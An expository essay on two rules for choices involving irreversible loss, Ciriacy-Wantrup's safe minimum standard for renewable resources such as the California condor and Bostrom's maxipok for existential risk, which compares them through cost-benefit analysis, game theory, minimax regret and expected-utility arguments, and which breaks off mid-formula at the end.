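# The safe minimum standard and maxipok: two rules for avoiding irreversible loss

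## What are the two rules, and what kind of choice do they address?

The safe minimum standard and maxipok are two rules for choices where one of the possible mistakes is irreversible. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, an agricultural economist at the University of California, proposed the safe minimum standard, a rule in the economics of conservation, in the early 1950s. A government that follows it keeps each renewable resource, such as a species or a soil, above the level at which its loss becomes irreversible, unless the cost to society is intolerably high. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford University, proposed maxipok in 2002 as a moral principle for acting on behalf of humanity as a whole. Someone who follows it maximizes the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either the premature extinction of Earth-originating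 intelligent life or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development.

### Oil and condors

In February 1971 the US Secretary of the Interior, Rogers Morton, had to decide whether to let an oil company in effect extend its lease inside the Sespe Condor Sanctuary, in the mountains of southern California. Officials believed that only 60 to 80 California condors were left, and about three quarters of the nesting sites were inside the sanctuary. Morton gave no estimate of what the oil was worth. He refused because the noise of drilling might drive the birds from their nests for good, according to the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Morton Refuses to Extend Lease to Drill for Oil in California* (1971).

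The economist Richard Bishop spent much of the 1970s on the same conflict. In *The Economics of Endangered Species*, Bishop (1977) reduced it to a choice about the condor's last major nesting area, which looked promising for oil and gas. Society could explore there, which would almost certainly kill off the species, or leave the area alone.

These options differ in whether they can be reversed, as well as in price. A later government can reverse a decision not to drill, because the oil will still be there in fifty years, though society bears the cost of waiting in the meantime. Nobody can reverse an extinction, and Bishop (1972), in *Conceptual Economic Issues in Conserving the California Condor*, described a decision that led to one as "binding on all future generations". In the strict sense, a loss is irreversible when no later effort can undo it. Ciriacy-Wantrup used the word more broadly.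 Seidl and Tisdell (2000), in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, explain that he mainly meant economic irreversibility, where recovery may still be physically possible but costs too much to be economic. On that reading, a resource can be lost well before the last specimen dies, and new technology or a change in what people want can shift the point at which the loss becomes irreversible.

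The other difficulty is that nobody knows what would be lost with the condor. Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities of the outcomes are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Uncertainty in this sense is often called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, and Seidl and Tisdell confirm that this is what Ciriacy-Wantrup meant by the term. An insurer with a century of fire records faces risk, while a government asked what condors will be worth to people in 2070 faces Knightian uncertainty. Bishop thought the government's position was even worse than this, because it doesn't have a list of the possible outcomes.

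Bishop's examples come mostly from medicine. Some American states had paid bounties on horseshoe crabs as pests before researchers found a use for them in detecting bacterial toxins. Chemists had screened only about 2 percent of the world's 200,000 or so flowering plant species for alkaloids, the family of compounds that includes morphine and quinine. The head of the Smithsonian Institution regarded the condor as a store of genetic information, unchanged for a million years, that future scientists might learn to read. Bishop conceded that the condor might never become a more important resource than it already was, but he based his case on society's inability to tell in advance.

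### Three ordinary ways to decide

Cost-benefit analysis is the standard economic method for a question like this. The analyst subtracts the costs of drilling from its benefits, does the same for preservation, and recommends the option with the larger net benefit. The analyst usually measures costs and benefits in money and discounts future amounts. At 4 percent a year, a benefit of $100 due in a century is worth about $2 today.

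Where the outcomes are a matter of chance, the usual measure is expected value. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

If a house worth $300,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down this year (the figures are invented), the expected loss is $300. An owner who cared only about expected money would turn down fire insurance that cost $400.

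Maximin is the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of the probabilities. A homeowner who followed it would buy the $400 policy, and would still buy it if the premium rose to $200,000, because that is less than the price of the house. Hardly anyone behaves this way. People insure when the premium is small compared with the possible loss, and go without insurance when the premium would ruin them. Bishop used this habit as the practical model for the safe minimum standard.

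Calculating expected value for the condor requires probabilities that nobody has. Maximin doesn't require probabilities, but it does require an estimate of how bad the worst case is, which is also missing for a species whose future uses are unknown. In *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, Margolis and Nævdal say that many environmental problems likewise involve future damage that is highly uncertain, could be severe, and is probably permanent. They include Ciriacy-Wantrup's proposal among the responses to such problems.

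### The safe minimum standard

Ciriacy-Wantrup came to the subject through farming. Born in Germany in 1906, he spent boyhood summers on his grandfather's farm and studied in Berlin, Vienna and Bonn, where his teachers treated care of the soil as part of running a farm properly. Vaughn (1997), in *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation*, traces the rule to this background more than to American land economics. German geographers called it *Raubwirtschaft*, or plunder economy, when farmers stripped the land and moved on. Ciriacy-Wantrup grew disaffected with Nazi Germany, took a post in California in 1938, and published an article that year on the permanence of destructive exploitation. His main work, *Resource Conservation: Economics and Policies*, appeared in 1952. It dealt with soils, water, plants and animals, which he called flow resources because their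 supply renews itself if people do not run it down too far.

While the book was in press, Ciriacy-Wantrup (1951) wrote a forty-page version for farmers, *Dollars and Sense in Conservation*. He pointed out that the plan with the highest likely profit may also bankrupt a farmer whose guesses about prices turn out badly wrong. A prudent farmer therefore gives up some profit for a plan that leaves room to adjust. He then applied the same reasoning to a nation. Some renewable resources have a "danger zone", below which they either cannot recover or can recover only at great expense. The passenger pigeon, for example, could not recover once its breeding stock was destroyed. Each such loss leaves a country with fewer ways to adapt to future change, and he wanted policy to "guard against even a remote possibility of national bankruptcy". The minimum goal, which he called the safe minimum standard,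 was to stay out of the danger zone.

He did not think cost-benefit analysis could do this job alone. According to economic theory, conservation policy should maximize the present value of net returns to society. He considered that even less realistic for a government than for a farmer, because many of the returns have no market price and the forecasts reach much further ahead. He thought it better to secure the minimum standard first and then improve on it step by step, through trial and error. He admitted that some of the effort spent on securing it would prove unnecessary, but he expected the cost to be moderate compared with what countries already spend on defense and public health.

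The historical part of the argument is weaker. Ciriacy-Wantrup held that civilizations had stagnated or perished because they became too specialized and inflexible, but he named none in the circular, and he granted that losing any given acreage might do a nation no harm. The rule can still be justified, since it requires only that a ruinous loss is possible and that the cost of avoiding it is modest. If the cost is not modest, the argument is much weaker.

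The cost clause lets protection give way when its social cost is intolerably high. It is absent from the early statements of the rule. In the circular, society should strive for the standard "under all conditions", and Seidl and Tisdell find the same phrase in the book. They trace the now familiar wording to Bishop's 1978 article *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, in which he argued that society should avoid extinction unless the social costs are "unacceptably large". The idea was not entirely his. In his 1977 paper, he credited work that Ciriacy-Wantrup published in 1967 and 1970 for the comparison with buying insurance, including the freedom to decline a policy that costs too much. Most later writers have followed Bishop's version, which is what "safe minimum standard" normally means. Bishop thought the cost of protecting the condor, which he put below $3 million a year, was easily acceptable.

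### Maxipok

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, began from a different worry. People have learned to live with fires, epidemics and wars largely by suffering them and doing better next time, but he argued that this method fails for a disaster that would end human history, because there would be no next time. His candidates included nuclear war, engineered pathogens, self-replicating nanotechnology and a badly programmed superintelligence. His subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the total probability of such a disaster below 25 percent. He also thought that people who want to do good scatter their effort over projects that feel rewarding but achieve little. Maxipok was meant to help them set priorities.

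Bostrom (2013) gave the fullest statement of the rule eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He kept the wording almost unchanged and worked out what counts as a catastrophe, explaining that an OK outcome requires more than survival. If humanity survived but never reached technological maturity, roughly the most advanced capabilities that are feasible, he would call that permanent stagnation and count it as an existential catastrophe too. He defends the rule on expected value, arguing that the future could hold so many lives that a very small reduction in the probability of losing it outweighs any ordinary good.

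Maxipok sounds like maximin, but Bostrom distinguished the two in both papers. Some existential risk will remain whatever we do. His example is the possibility that a collapse of the physical vacuum, set off in a distant galaxy, is already on its way here. The worst case is therefore extinction under every option, so maximin would favor whichever action is most enjoyable if the end is near. In Bostrom's words, it implies that people should "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Maxipok avoids this result because it depends on the probability of catastrophe, which human action can change.

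Maxipok therefore needs probabilities in the kind of case where Knight would say there are none. Bostrom answers that the relevant probability is the degree of belief an ideally reasonable observer would have, given the evidence available now. In this sense, a cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. He accepts that no rigorous statistical method will give precise probabilities for the most speculative threats, but he does not see this as a reason to treat them as negligible.

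### Why compare them

Ciriacy-Wantrup died in 1980, more than two decades before Bostrom named his rule, so any comparison has to be inferred from their writings. Both rules treat irreversible loss as a separate category, and for a similar reason. Ciriacy-Wantrup accepted trial and error as long as a resource stayed out of the danger zone, and Bostrom rejects it where a single error would be final. Both men feared stagnation as well as destruction. Both also offered their rules as practical guides. Ciriacy-Wantrup suggested writing the standard into working practices such as terracing a slope or leaving seed trees in a felled forest, and Bostrom calls maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb.

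The safe minimum standard and maxipok depart from ordinary cost-benefit analysis in different ways. Ciriacy-Wantrup doubted that anyone could complete such an analysis, and gave a physical limit priority over it. Bostrom accepts its logic but believes the loss of humanity's whole future is so large that other costs and benefits seldom matter.

The rules also differ in scale. The safe minimum standard applies even when only one species of vulture is at stake. Maxipok offers almost no guidance on the Sespe sanctuary, because Bostrom lists threats to the Earth's biodiversity among the "endurable" risks, which may be grave but which humanity could recover from or learn to cope with.

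The most visible difference between the rules is that the safe minimum standard, as Bishop formulated it, lets society accept the loss if protection costs too much, while maxipok has no such exception. In 2002 Bostrom called for a willingness to take decisive preventive action and to bear its moral and economic costs. He grants that preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end and that the rule is not absolute, so something could in principle outweigh it, but he doesn't say how high the costs would have to be to justify setting it aside.

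## What does the safe minimum standard protect, and where does it draw the line?

The safe minimum standard covers species, soils, forests, grazing land, groundwater basins and scenic places, because the way people use these resources now affects how much of them there will be later. It excludes metal ores, because their supply does not renew, and sunlight, because using it today does not reduce tomorrow's supply. Ciriacy-Wantrup wrote of the "danger zone" in his circular for farmers. He renamed it the "critical zone" in his book, and economists have kept that name.

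### The critical zone

Suppose a valley holds 5,000 antelope (the figures are invented). If hunters reduce the herd to 2,000, a closed season will bring it back at almost no cost. At 800, the government also has to buy grazing land. At 400, the herd could still recover, but only with captive breeding and years of armed guards, which would cost more than anyone thinks the herd is worth, so nobody will pay for it. At 50, inbreeding and a couple of bad winters will wipe it out no matter how much anyone spends.

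Seidl and Tisdell graph the amount of the resource along the bottom and the cost of reversing its decline up the side. At the economic threshold, T, recovery stops being worth its cost. In the valley, T is 400 antelope. The biological threshold, below which no amount of money can reverse the decline, lies somewhere between T and zero. The critical zone runs from T up to a higher level, V, and a government meets the safe minimum standard by never letting the stock fall below V.

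The government could let the herd fall to 401 if everyone knew T exactly, but T depends on the cost of a rescue that nobody has yet attempted, and that cost varies with how quickly and completely society wants the resource back. If experts in the valley thought T might lie anywhere between 300 and 700, a standard of 401 could be too low, so a cautious government would set V above 700. Seidl and Tisdell complain that several economists writing in the 1990s left out this margin. Those economists assumed that an analyst could calculate the threshold and let the resource run down almost to it, which defeats the purpose of the rule.

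Writers also disagree about where the zone begins. Bishop wrote in 1972 that an animal species reaches it when preventing extinction becomes physically impossible or exceedingly expensive, which is roughly at T. *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, by Bishop and Scott, places it earlier, when so few animals or so little habitat remain that the species' future is in doubt and any further decline risks extinction. The difference matters for species such as the condor. By 1977 only about 50 condors were left, the population showed no sign of responding to protection, and Bishop conceded that the species might already have crossed its critical zone. A government that waits until a species enters the zone can still save it at a reasonable price under Bishop and Scott's definition, but not under the 1972 one.

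### A threshold that moves

Ciriacy-Wantrup thought that social institutions, as well as technology and wants, could move the economic threshold. His circular gives an example from farming. Owners had abandoned some soils because restoring them would have cost too much. The decline was economically irreversible until the price of farm products rose years later and brought the land back into cultivation.

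Land can look healthy after a change that may be too expensive to reverse. In parts of the northern Great Lakes states, logging and repeated burning had let less valuable species replace the valuable ones entirely. These forests could have good plant cover and no serious erosion, but Ciriacy-Wantrup thought restoring them to their former uses might be too expensive. Whether the change counts as a loss depends on what people want from a forest.

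Biological irreversibility is a question of fact, even if nobody yet knows the answer. Economic irreversibility also involves a judgment about what recovery is worth, so Seidl and Tisdell call the decision about it normative. Ciriacy-Wantrup emphasized present uncertainty and the importance of erring on the safe side, and did not count on later changes to lower the economic threshold toward the biological one.

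If people care little about a species, they will pay little to bring it back, so under his definition its decline becomes economically irreversible while plenty of animals remain. Taken literally, the rule would then have the odd effect of requiring a larger surviving population for an unloved species than for an equally vulnerable one that everybody admires. Presumably the rule avoids this because today's valuation is uncertain, as the states that paid bounties on horseshoe crabs eventually found. But then a government can't derive the threshold from present prices, and someone has to judge what later generations may want.

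### How many animals are enough?

The obvious place to draw the line for a species is its minimum viable population, the smallest population with a chosen chance of surviving for a chosen length of time. Some economists have treated this number as the safe minimum standard. The objection is that nobody can calculate it reliably.

Seidl and Tisdell draw on a 1993 article by Hohl and Tisdell to make this case. Small populations face several uncertainties at once. Inbreeding may weaken them, a run of chance deaths may leave too few breeding females, the weather may turn bad, or the food supply may fail. Each population is also different, so biologists would need to study each one separately. Seidl and Tisdell conclude that in most cases biologists cannot determine the minimum. They expect the problem to get worse as global change widens the range of possible events and pollution and broken-up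 habitats leave ecosystems less able to recover.

Conservation agencies often have to set goals for species they know little about, so a general figure for the minimum viable population would save a great deal of work. In *Minimum viable populations*, Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011) examined whether such a "magic number" exists. Traill (2010) reviewed several decades of estimates and concluded that a population needs thousands of individuals, not hundreds, to have an acceptable chance of surviving environmental swings and catastrophes and to keep evolving. Many official targets are far lower.

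Even a perfect biological model would not say what probability is acceptable. Suppose a population has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying out each year, and that this chance stays constant. Its chance of surviving a century is

0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

while its chance of surviving a thousand years is

0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

A government might call this population safe if it plans for a century, but probably not if it plans for a millennium. Wilhere (2008) calls the belief that science alone can settle such questions the "how-much-is-enough myth". This belief may lead scientists to mislead policy makers unintentionally, and may lead policy makers to leave scientists a decision that policy makers should make. Bishop and Scott say that, in practice, a government achieves the standard when survival has a "very high probability", which still leaves policy makers to decide how much safety is enough.

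The economist Robert Berrens has answered this objection by pointing out that a full cost-benefit analysis needs even more knowledge. To put a value on protecting the condor, an analyst would have to solve the same biological problem, estimating the chance of extinction with and without drilling, and then estimate what the bird's loss would cost people for centuries. So anyone who rejects the safe minimum standard because the biology is too uncertain can't consistently recommend cost-benefit analysis instead. The reply is less useful to a wildlife agency that has to choose between a target of 500 birds and one of 5,000, since the larger target may require far more land. But the agency doesn't always need a precise figure, since a population of 50 condors, for example, is too small on any of these estimates.

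### Practices instead of a number

Ciriacy-Wantrup had mostly avoided a single figure. He wrote in his book that physical conditions near the critical zone varied so much that it was "generally impractical" to define the standard for each resource as one rate of flow. He preferred to define it by conditions to maintain or practices to require, and the circular gives examples of both.

| Resource | Condition to maintain | Practice to require |
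|---|---|---|
| Soil | No gullies, or erosion below a set volume per acre | Plowing along the contours, mulching, strip cropping |
| Forest | Fires burn no more than a set share of the area | Removing the debris left by logging |
| Water | Pollution stays within a set limit, such as a bacterial count | Capping wells properly, treating polluted surface water |
| Grazing land | A set weight of forage remains after the season | A maximum number of animals per acre |

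He also allowed limits on quantities, such as the one on grazing animals. A cap works when a resource has one main use, such as pumping water from a basin. It works badly on a farm with many products, because a limit on total output would need a common unit, such as calories or tons of dry matter, that has little to do with the state of the soil. Practices are also easier than caps to adapt to local conditions.

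In 1961 he proposed what he called a "fishy" standard for rivers, which required enough dissolved oxygen in the water to keep fish healthy. He liked it because nobody had to put a money value on clean water, which he considered the hardest part of a cost-benefit analysis. Seidl and Tisdell find a similar preference in communities that manage fisheries and other resources in common. These communities tend to regulate how, when and where members harvest, but seldom how much they take.

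Standards that require specific practices, such as terracing, are practical to enforce because an inspector can check a terrace more easily than the long-run fertility of a hillside. They still leave uncertainty, since a farmer can follow every required practice and lose soil anyway. Somebody has to judge beforehand whether the practices will be enough.

Ciriacy-Wantrup attached one economic condition. It was not sufficient, he wrote, to show that a practice kept a resource out of the critical zone. The government also had to show that no other practice or combination of practices would do the same job more cheaply, counting all costs to society. In symbols, if x is a set of practices, C(x) its total social cost and S(x) the stock that results, the government should

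minimize C(x), subject to S(x) ≥ V

An analyst using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would instead maximize B(x) − C(x), where B(x) is the benefit. The first calculation does not contain B(x), so the government can do it without knowing what the condor is worth, but it still has to know which practices will keep the stock above V.

The costs of protection can also be smaller than they first appear. Bishop pointed out that leaving oil under the condor's habitat does not cost society the oil's full value if the same amount is available elsewhere. If a barrel costs $6 to produce and deliver from the habitat and $8 from another field (again, invented figures), leaving it in the ground costs $2. Where land controls also protect watersheds and hiking country, the analyst should count only part of their cost as the cost of protecting the condor.

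### From "under all conditions" to "unacceptably large"

Ciriacy-Wantrup expected these costs to be small in most cases if people had caused the decline and the government acted in time. If they were small, a standard that society should realize "under all conditions" was not especially demanding. Seidl and Tisdell note that he was writing when conservation problems were still mainly local, and they doubt that the costs can still be assumed to be small. If the costs can be large, a rule without exceptions is much harder to defend.

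Bishop's exception for "unacceptably large" costs deals with that difficulty, but scholars disagree about whether it changed the rule or only spelled out what Ciriacy-Wantrup had meant. Seidl and Tisdell think it changed the rule. They say Bishop tried to ground the standard in game theory and added the exception to get around the problems he met there. Bishop said that economics alone could not determine which costs were unacceptable, but other economists took his wording as an invitation to decide by cost-benefit analysis. Rolfe, for example, treated the standard as little more than a way to flag cases that deserve a closer look. Seidl and Tisdell regard this as the reverse of the original plan, in which society set the standard first and economists then looked for the cheapest way to meet it.

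Bishop and Scott see the exception for excessive costs as consistent with Ciriacy-Wantrup's original standard. They note that he called the standard "an objective of conservation policy" and infer that other objectives could presumably take precedence. He also described it as often the "most practical approximation of the social optimum". If the standard was a stand-in for maximizing society's net benefits, it would make sense to drop it when the costs were clearly out of proportion. Vaughn, in his profile of Ciriacy-Wantrup, also presents the exception as part of the standard.

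The early texts fit the first reading better. The circular's phrase "striven for" leaves room for failure, but the book describes the standard as "actually" realized under all conditions, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as one objective among several. The circular's advice on conservation policy in general also supports the first reading. Where restrictions would put too heavy a burden on a farmer, Ciriacy-Wantrup suggested that the public might compensate the farmer or buy the land, which would shift the expense to the public and leave the protection in place.

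When Bishop and Scott argued for continuity, Bishop was also defending his own version of the rule. But he did not add the exception for cost against the wishes of his teacher, Ciriacy-Wantrup. The insurance reasoning behind it came from Ciriacy-Wantrup's later work, and Bishop thanked him for reviewing a draft of the 1977 paper that set it out. Most likely, the 1952 rule had no exception for cost, and Ciriacy-Wantrup had come to accept one by the late 1960s.

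## Can decision theory justify the safe minimum standard?

The comparison with insurance explains why people find the safe minimum standard reasonable, but it doesn't show that a government ought to follow it. To show that, Ciriacy-Wantrup turned to game theory, which was still new when he wrote his book. In a passage that Bishop and Scott quote, he called the standard a "conceptual relative" of one of game theory's solutions and described conservation as "man playing against nature". Bishop developed the idea in the 1970s but helped to refute it in 1991. Economists have since drawn other justifications from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Several of these support a standard, but only under particular conditions.

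### Two games against nature

In a game against nature, a government chooses an action without knowing the state of the world or assigning probabilities to the possible states. Its loss depends on both the action and the state. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop proposed choosing the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. This rule, called minimax loss, is the maximin rule stated in terms of losses.

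Suppose preserving a species costs C = $3 million, and a disease will cost society L = $300 million if doctors have no cure. In the insurance game, the government knows the species holds the cure but doesn't know whether the disease will come. If it preserves the species, it loses $3 million either way. If it develops the habitat, it loses nothing if the disease never comes and $300 million if it does. The largest possible loss is $3 million with preservation and $300 million with development, so minimax loss favors preservation.

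Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, pointed out that a different game is equally plausible. In this lottery game, the disease is certain to come, but the government doesn't know whether the species holds a cure. If it preserves the species and there is a cure, it loses only the $3 million it spent on preservation. If there is no cure, it also suffers the disease and loses $303 million in total. If it develops the habitat, it loses $300 million either way. The largest possible loss is $303 million with preservation and $300 million with development, so minimax loss favors extinction.

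The result of the lottery game doesn't depend on these particular numbers. The disease may go uncured whether or not the government preserves the species, so the worst outcome is C + L if it preserves and L if it develops. A government following minimax loss would therefore let the species go extinct even if saving it cost one dollar and the cure were almost certain to exist. Bostrom's objection to maximin, that the worst case is human extinction under every option, has the same form.

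The condor's situation is closer to the lottery game than to the insurance game, because nobody knows whether the bird holds a cure. Future diseases are also unknown. When a single game includes both uncertainties, the largest loss from preserving is 303, which occurs if a disease arrives that the species can't cure, while the largest loss from developing is still 300. Minimax loss therefore supports preservation only if the government already knows the species would be useful, and Bishop's whole case was that it can't know this. Ready and Bishop concluded that the standard has intuitive appeal but that game theory cannot motivate it.

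Bishop had already criticized minimax loss in his 1977 paper, using what is essentially the insurance game. If the largest possible loss from the condor's extinction were $300 million, a society that followed the rule rigidly would spend $299,999,999 to prevent that loss, however unlikely it was. Margolis and Nævdal say this strategy amounts to assuming that the worst outcome is certain. That may be wise against an opponent who gains whatever you lose, but Bishop and Scott concede that nature is not such an opponent.

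In practice, Bishop relied on low costs to deal with the problem. If protection is cheap, nobody can call it extravagant, and he thought a decision maker could then be more confident that preservation minimized the largest possible loss. The lottery game undermines that confidence, because preservation has the larger maximum loss in that game however little it costs.

### Regret instead of loss

Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safe minimum standard*, argued that game theory could justify the standard after all if economists replaced minimax loss with minimax regret. The regret of an action, in a given state of the world, is the difference between the loss it brings and the loss from the best action for that state. Minimax regret means choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here are both games, in millions of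 dollars:

| Game and state of the world | Loss if preserved | Loss if developed | Regret if preserved | Regret if developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance: disease comes | 3 | 300 | 0 | 297 |
| Insurance: no disease | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Lottery: species holds a cure | 3 | 300 | 0 | 297 |
| Lottery: no cure | 303 | 300 | 3 | 0 |

The regrets are the same in both games. The largest is C for preserving and L − C for developing, so the government should preserve the species when

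C < L − C, or C < L/2

Palmini's paper also identifies the flaw in minimax loss. In the two states where the species turns out to be useless, the lottery losses equal the insurance losses plus 300. The government can't do anything about that 300, so it shouldn't affect the choice. The mathematician John Milnor had formalized this as bonus invariance, the requirement that adding the same amount to the result of every action in one state should leave the choice unchanged. Minimax loss violates this requirement, but minimax regret satisfies it because the common amount cancels out when regret is calculated by subtraction.

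Minimax regret also limits what a government would pay to save the species. If the worst loss is $300 million, it would pay up to $150 million, whereas under minimax loss in the insurance game it would pay up to the full $300 million. Palmini accepts that the standard is then not absolute, because it depends on the size of the development benefits that society gives up. But the burden of argument moves to the developers, who have to show that those benefits are large enough.

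Half of the worst possible loss is a very high price for preserving a species that is unlikely to prevent that loss. A government that went by expected value would preserve the species when pL > C, where p is the probability that the species will be needed and will work. With p = 1/2, the limit is L/2, so in these games minimax regret has the same effect as assuming a 50 percent chance that the species will prevent the loss. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from extinction would be $300,000, but a government using minimax regret would still be willing to pay $150 million.

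The choice can also depend on an option the government rejects. Suppose that in the insurance game someone proposes a resort on the species' habitat. It would earn $400 million if there were no outbreak, but its crowds would raise the loss from an outbreak to $800 million. The largest regret from building the resort is $797 million, so the government rejects it. But the resort's possible profit raises the largest regret from preserving the species to $403 million, and from the original development to $400 million. The government therefore switches from preserving the species to the original development.

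### Choosing without probabilities

A government that has no probabilities for the possible events could treat them all as equally likely. This is the principle of insufficient reason, which Bishop and Scott trace back to Bernoulli. They reject it using the example of a dam that will cool the river downstream. If the water gets too cold, a species of fish can no longer spawn there, and nobody can predict whether it will. The dam will also change how sediment settles, which may or may not create new spawning grounds in warmer water.

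An analyst might list two events, extinction and survival, and give each a probability of 1/2. Another might list three and give each 1/3: extinction, survival because the water stays warm enough, and survival because the fish find new spawning grounds. If losing the fish would cost $300 million and canceling the dam $120 million (invented figures), the expected loss from building the dam is $150 million on the first list and $100 million on the second. Whether the government canceled the dam would then depend on how the analyst had divided up the possibilities.

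The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz asked in 1972 which ways of choosing are rational for someone who has no reason to single out any state of the world. According to Bishop and Scott, Arrow and Hurwicz started from four axioms and found that such a person would consider only the best and worst outcomes of each action. This avoids the dam problem, since splitting survival into two cases changes neither the best nor the worst outcome. Maximin is one rule of this kind.

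This answers the complaint that maximin is irrational, but it gives the safe minimum standard only limited support. The axioms also permit maximax, the rule of choosing the action with the best possible outcome, which a developer could invoke just as legitimately. They don't help with the lottery game either, where maximin itself leads to extinction. They also exclude Palmini's solution, minimax regret, because regret depends on what the other actions would have achieved in the same state, and not only on an action's own best and worst outcomes. A defender of the standard therefore can't rely on both minimax regret and the four axioms.

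Woodward and Bishop's *How to Decide When Experts Disagree* (1997) brought Arrow and Hurwicz's result into environmental policy. Under the axioms, a minister whose advisers disagree, and who has no grounds for trusting one more than another, should look at the extremes rather than settle on something in the middle, as a minister normally would. The paper applied such rules to global warming using DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. If five experts expected warming to cost 1, 2, 2, 3 and 20 percent of income (invented figures), a minister who chose by maximin would prepare for 20. The minister would do the same if 99 experts out of 100 expected little damage and one expected a 20 percent loss, so the choice of experts could decide the policy.

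Usually people know something about the probabilities, even if only that a chance lies "between 40 and 60 percent". Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases in 1989. For each action, one calculates the expected loss using whichever probability in the range makes that loss largest, and then picks the action with the smallest expected loss. Bishop and Scott call rules of this kind "maximin-like" and count them as support for the standard.

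This support is uneven across the two games, however. Suppose experts put the chance of the bad event in the insurance game, or of a cure in the lottery game, between 0.5 and 5 percent. In the insurance game, the worst case for developing is 5 percent, which gives an expected loss of $15 million, so preserving at $3 million is better. In the lottery game, the worst case for preserving is 0.5 percent, which gives an expected loss of 3 + 0.995 × 300 = $301.5 million. Developing loses $300 million, so the government lets the species die out. Preserving is the better choice in both games only if even the lowest probability in the range is above C/L, which is 1 percent here. The two games can therefore still give different answers, though in fewer cases than under minimax loss.

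Economists still work on rules of this kind. Heal and Millner (2017) give climate change and biodiversity loss as their two main examples of uncertainty so great that expected utility may not capture important features of people's preferences.

### When nobody can list the outcomes

All of these rules require a list of possible states and the loss in each one. Bishop had already said in the 1970s that a government doesn't have such a list. He and Scott call this condition "nescience", in which decision makers know that surprises are possible.

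Even the known possibilities are hard to value. If a species may hold a cure for some cancer, an analyst has to guess when doctors will develop it, how common the cancer will be by then, what other treatments will exist and how rich the patients will be. The probabilities of the known outcomes are also hard to assign, because they have to add up to one minus the probability of a surprise, and nobody has a way to estimate that.

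The economist Charles Perrings proposed a partial solution in 1991, which Bishop and Scott illustrate with a factory that pollutes a river. The analyst uses expected cost for effects whose probabilities can be estimated from past experience, such as the effect on recreational fishing. Suppose the pollution will also wipe out an aquatic species that might offer clues to treating cancer, and nobody can estimate how likely that is. The analyst then adds the full value of the worst loss that decision makers find believable. Bishop and Scott aren't convinced, because what people find believable will change as they learn more, and sensible decision makers would want to allow for that now.

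Bishop and Scott also admit that maximin doesn't really fit nescience, since it needs a complete list too. They think the worst consequence anyone can imagine is probably not a good enough basis for policy. Instead, they offer Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. People can't solve problems this complex, so they use simplified models and rules of thumb, which can be reasonable given how little time and information they have. Bishop and Scott "wonder whether" a rational decision maker in this position would adopt the safe minimum standard as one of those rules, and they leave the full theory to future research.

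That modest claim may be right, but nescience by itself doesn't favor preservation, because a surprise can also be unpleasant. A species that a government saves at great expense might turn out to carry a new disease. The case for preservation also has to rest on irreversibility, since a later government can usually get rid of a troublesome animal but can't bring back a useful one that has gone extinct. Economists who do use probabilities have their own way of accounting for irreversibility.

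### The expected-utility reply

Most economists would say that a government should form the best subjective probabilities it can and maximize expected utility, where utility measures how much people value an outcome. Utility can give extra weight to large losses, so the theory can accommodate a society that dislikes risk.

From this point of view, the dam example counts against the principle of insufficient reason, but not against using probabilities. If a biologist thinks the fish has a 30 percent chance of dying out and then learns that it could survive in two ways rather than one, the biologist has no reason to change that figure, because the remaining 70 percent covers both ways.

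The government doesn't need a precise probability either. If we ignore risk aversion, preservation is worth paying $3 million for in both the insurance game and the lottery game if the chance that it will prevent a $300 million loss is more than 1 percent. Unlike minimax loss, expected value gives the same answer in both games. A government that refuses to state a probability still has to decide, and if it drills, it acts as though the chance were less than 1 percent.

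Irreversibility enters the calculation through what economists call quasi-option value, the extra value of avoiding an irreversible step when new information is on the way. Suppose the oil under a habitat is worth $40 million and there is a 10 percent chance that the species holds a cure worth $300 million. Drilling now yields 40, while preserving the species forever has an expected value of 30, so drilling looks better. But suppose biologists can settle the question within five years, and waiting costs $6 million. The expected value of waiting is

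0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 40 − 6 = $60 million

Bishop noted in 1977 that this value is positive whatever a person's attitude to risk, and that nobody had a method for measuring it in practice.

Expected-utility theory gives a reason to preserve species, but it doesn't guarantee that the expected benefits will exceed the costs. Simpson and Craft estimated in 1996 that one additional species was worth about $33,000 for drug research, on assumptions that many would consider generous. They put the loss from the extinction of a quarter of all species at $111 billion, or about 0.01 percent of projected world output. If drug research were the only benefit, hardly any species would justify spending $3 million a year.

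Bishop and Scott reply that Simpson and Craft left out agriculture, energy and the services that keep ecosystems working. They also object to the assumption that one drug can readily replace another. Simpson and Craft had remarked that aspirin helps with some symptoms of AIDS, which Bishop and Scott think would be little comfort to patients. Craft and Simpson found in 1999 that the estimate depends on the economic model used. This weakens both the estimate and the break-even argument. Judging whether a chance exceeds 1 percent is manageable when the possible loss is known to be $300 million, but much harder when the loss could be $33,000 or the collapse of a major crop.

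### Models in which the resource changes over time

The games describe a single decision, whereas a government manages a lake or an animal population year after year. Margolis and Nævdal studied a repeated problem like this and found conditions under which a safe minimum standard maximizes conventional, discounted social welfare, without using minimax.

Imagine a lake with the only population of some fish. Up to a certain level of pollution, the fish are safe. Beyond that edge, there is some chance each year that they will die out, and the chance grows with the pollution. Their extinction would cost society an amount A every year from then on. In Margolis and Nævdal's main example, with the symbols simplified, the government should let pollution rise to the edge and hold it there if

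A ≥ k + r(r + d)m/s

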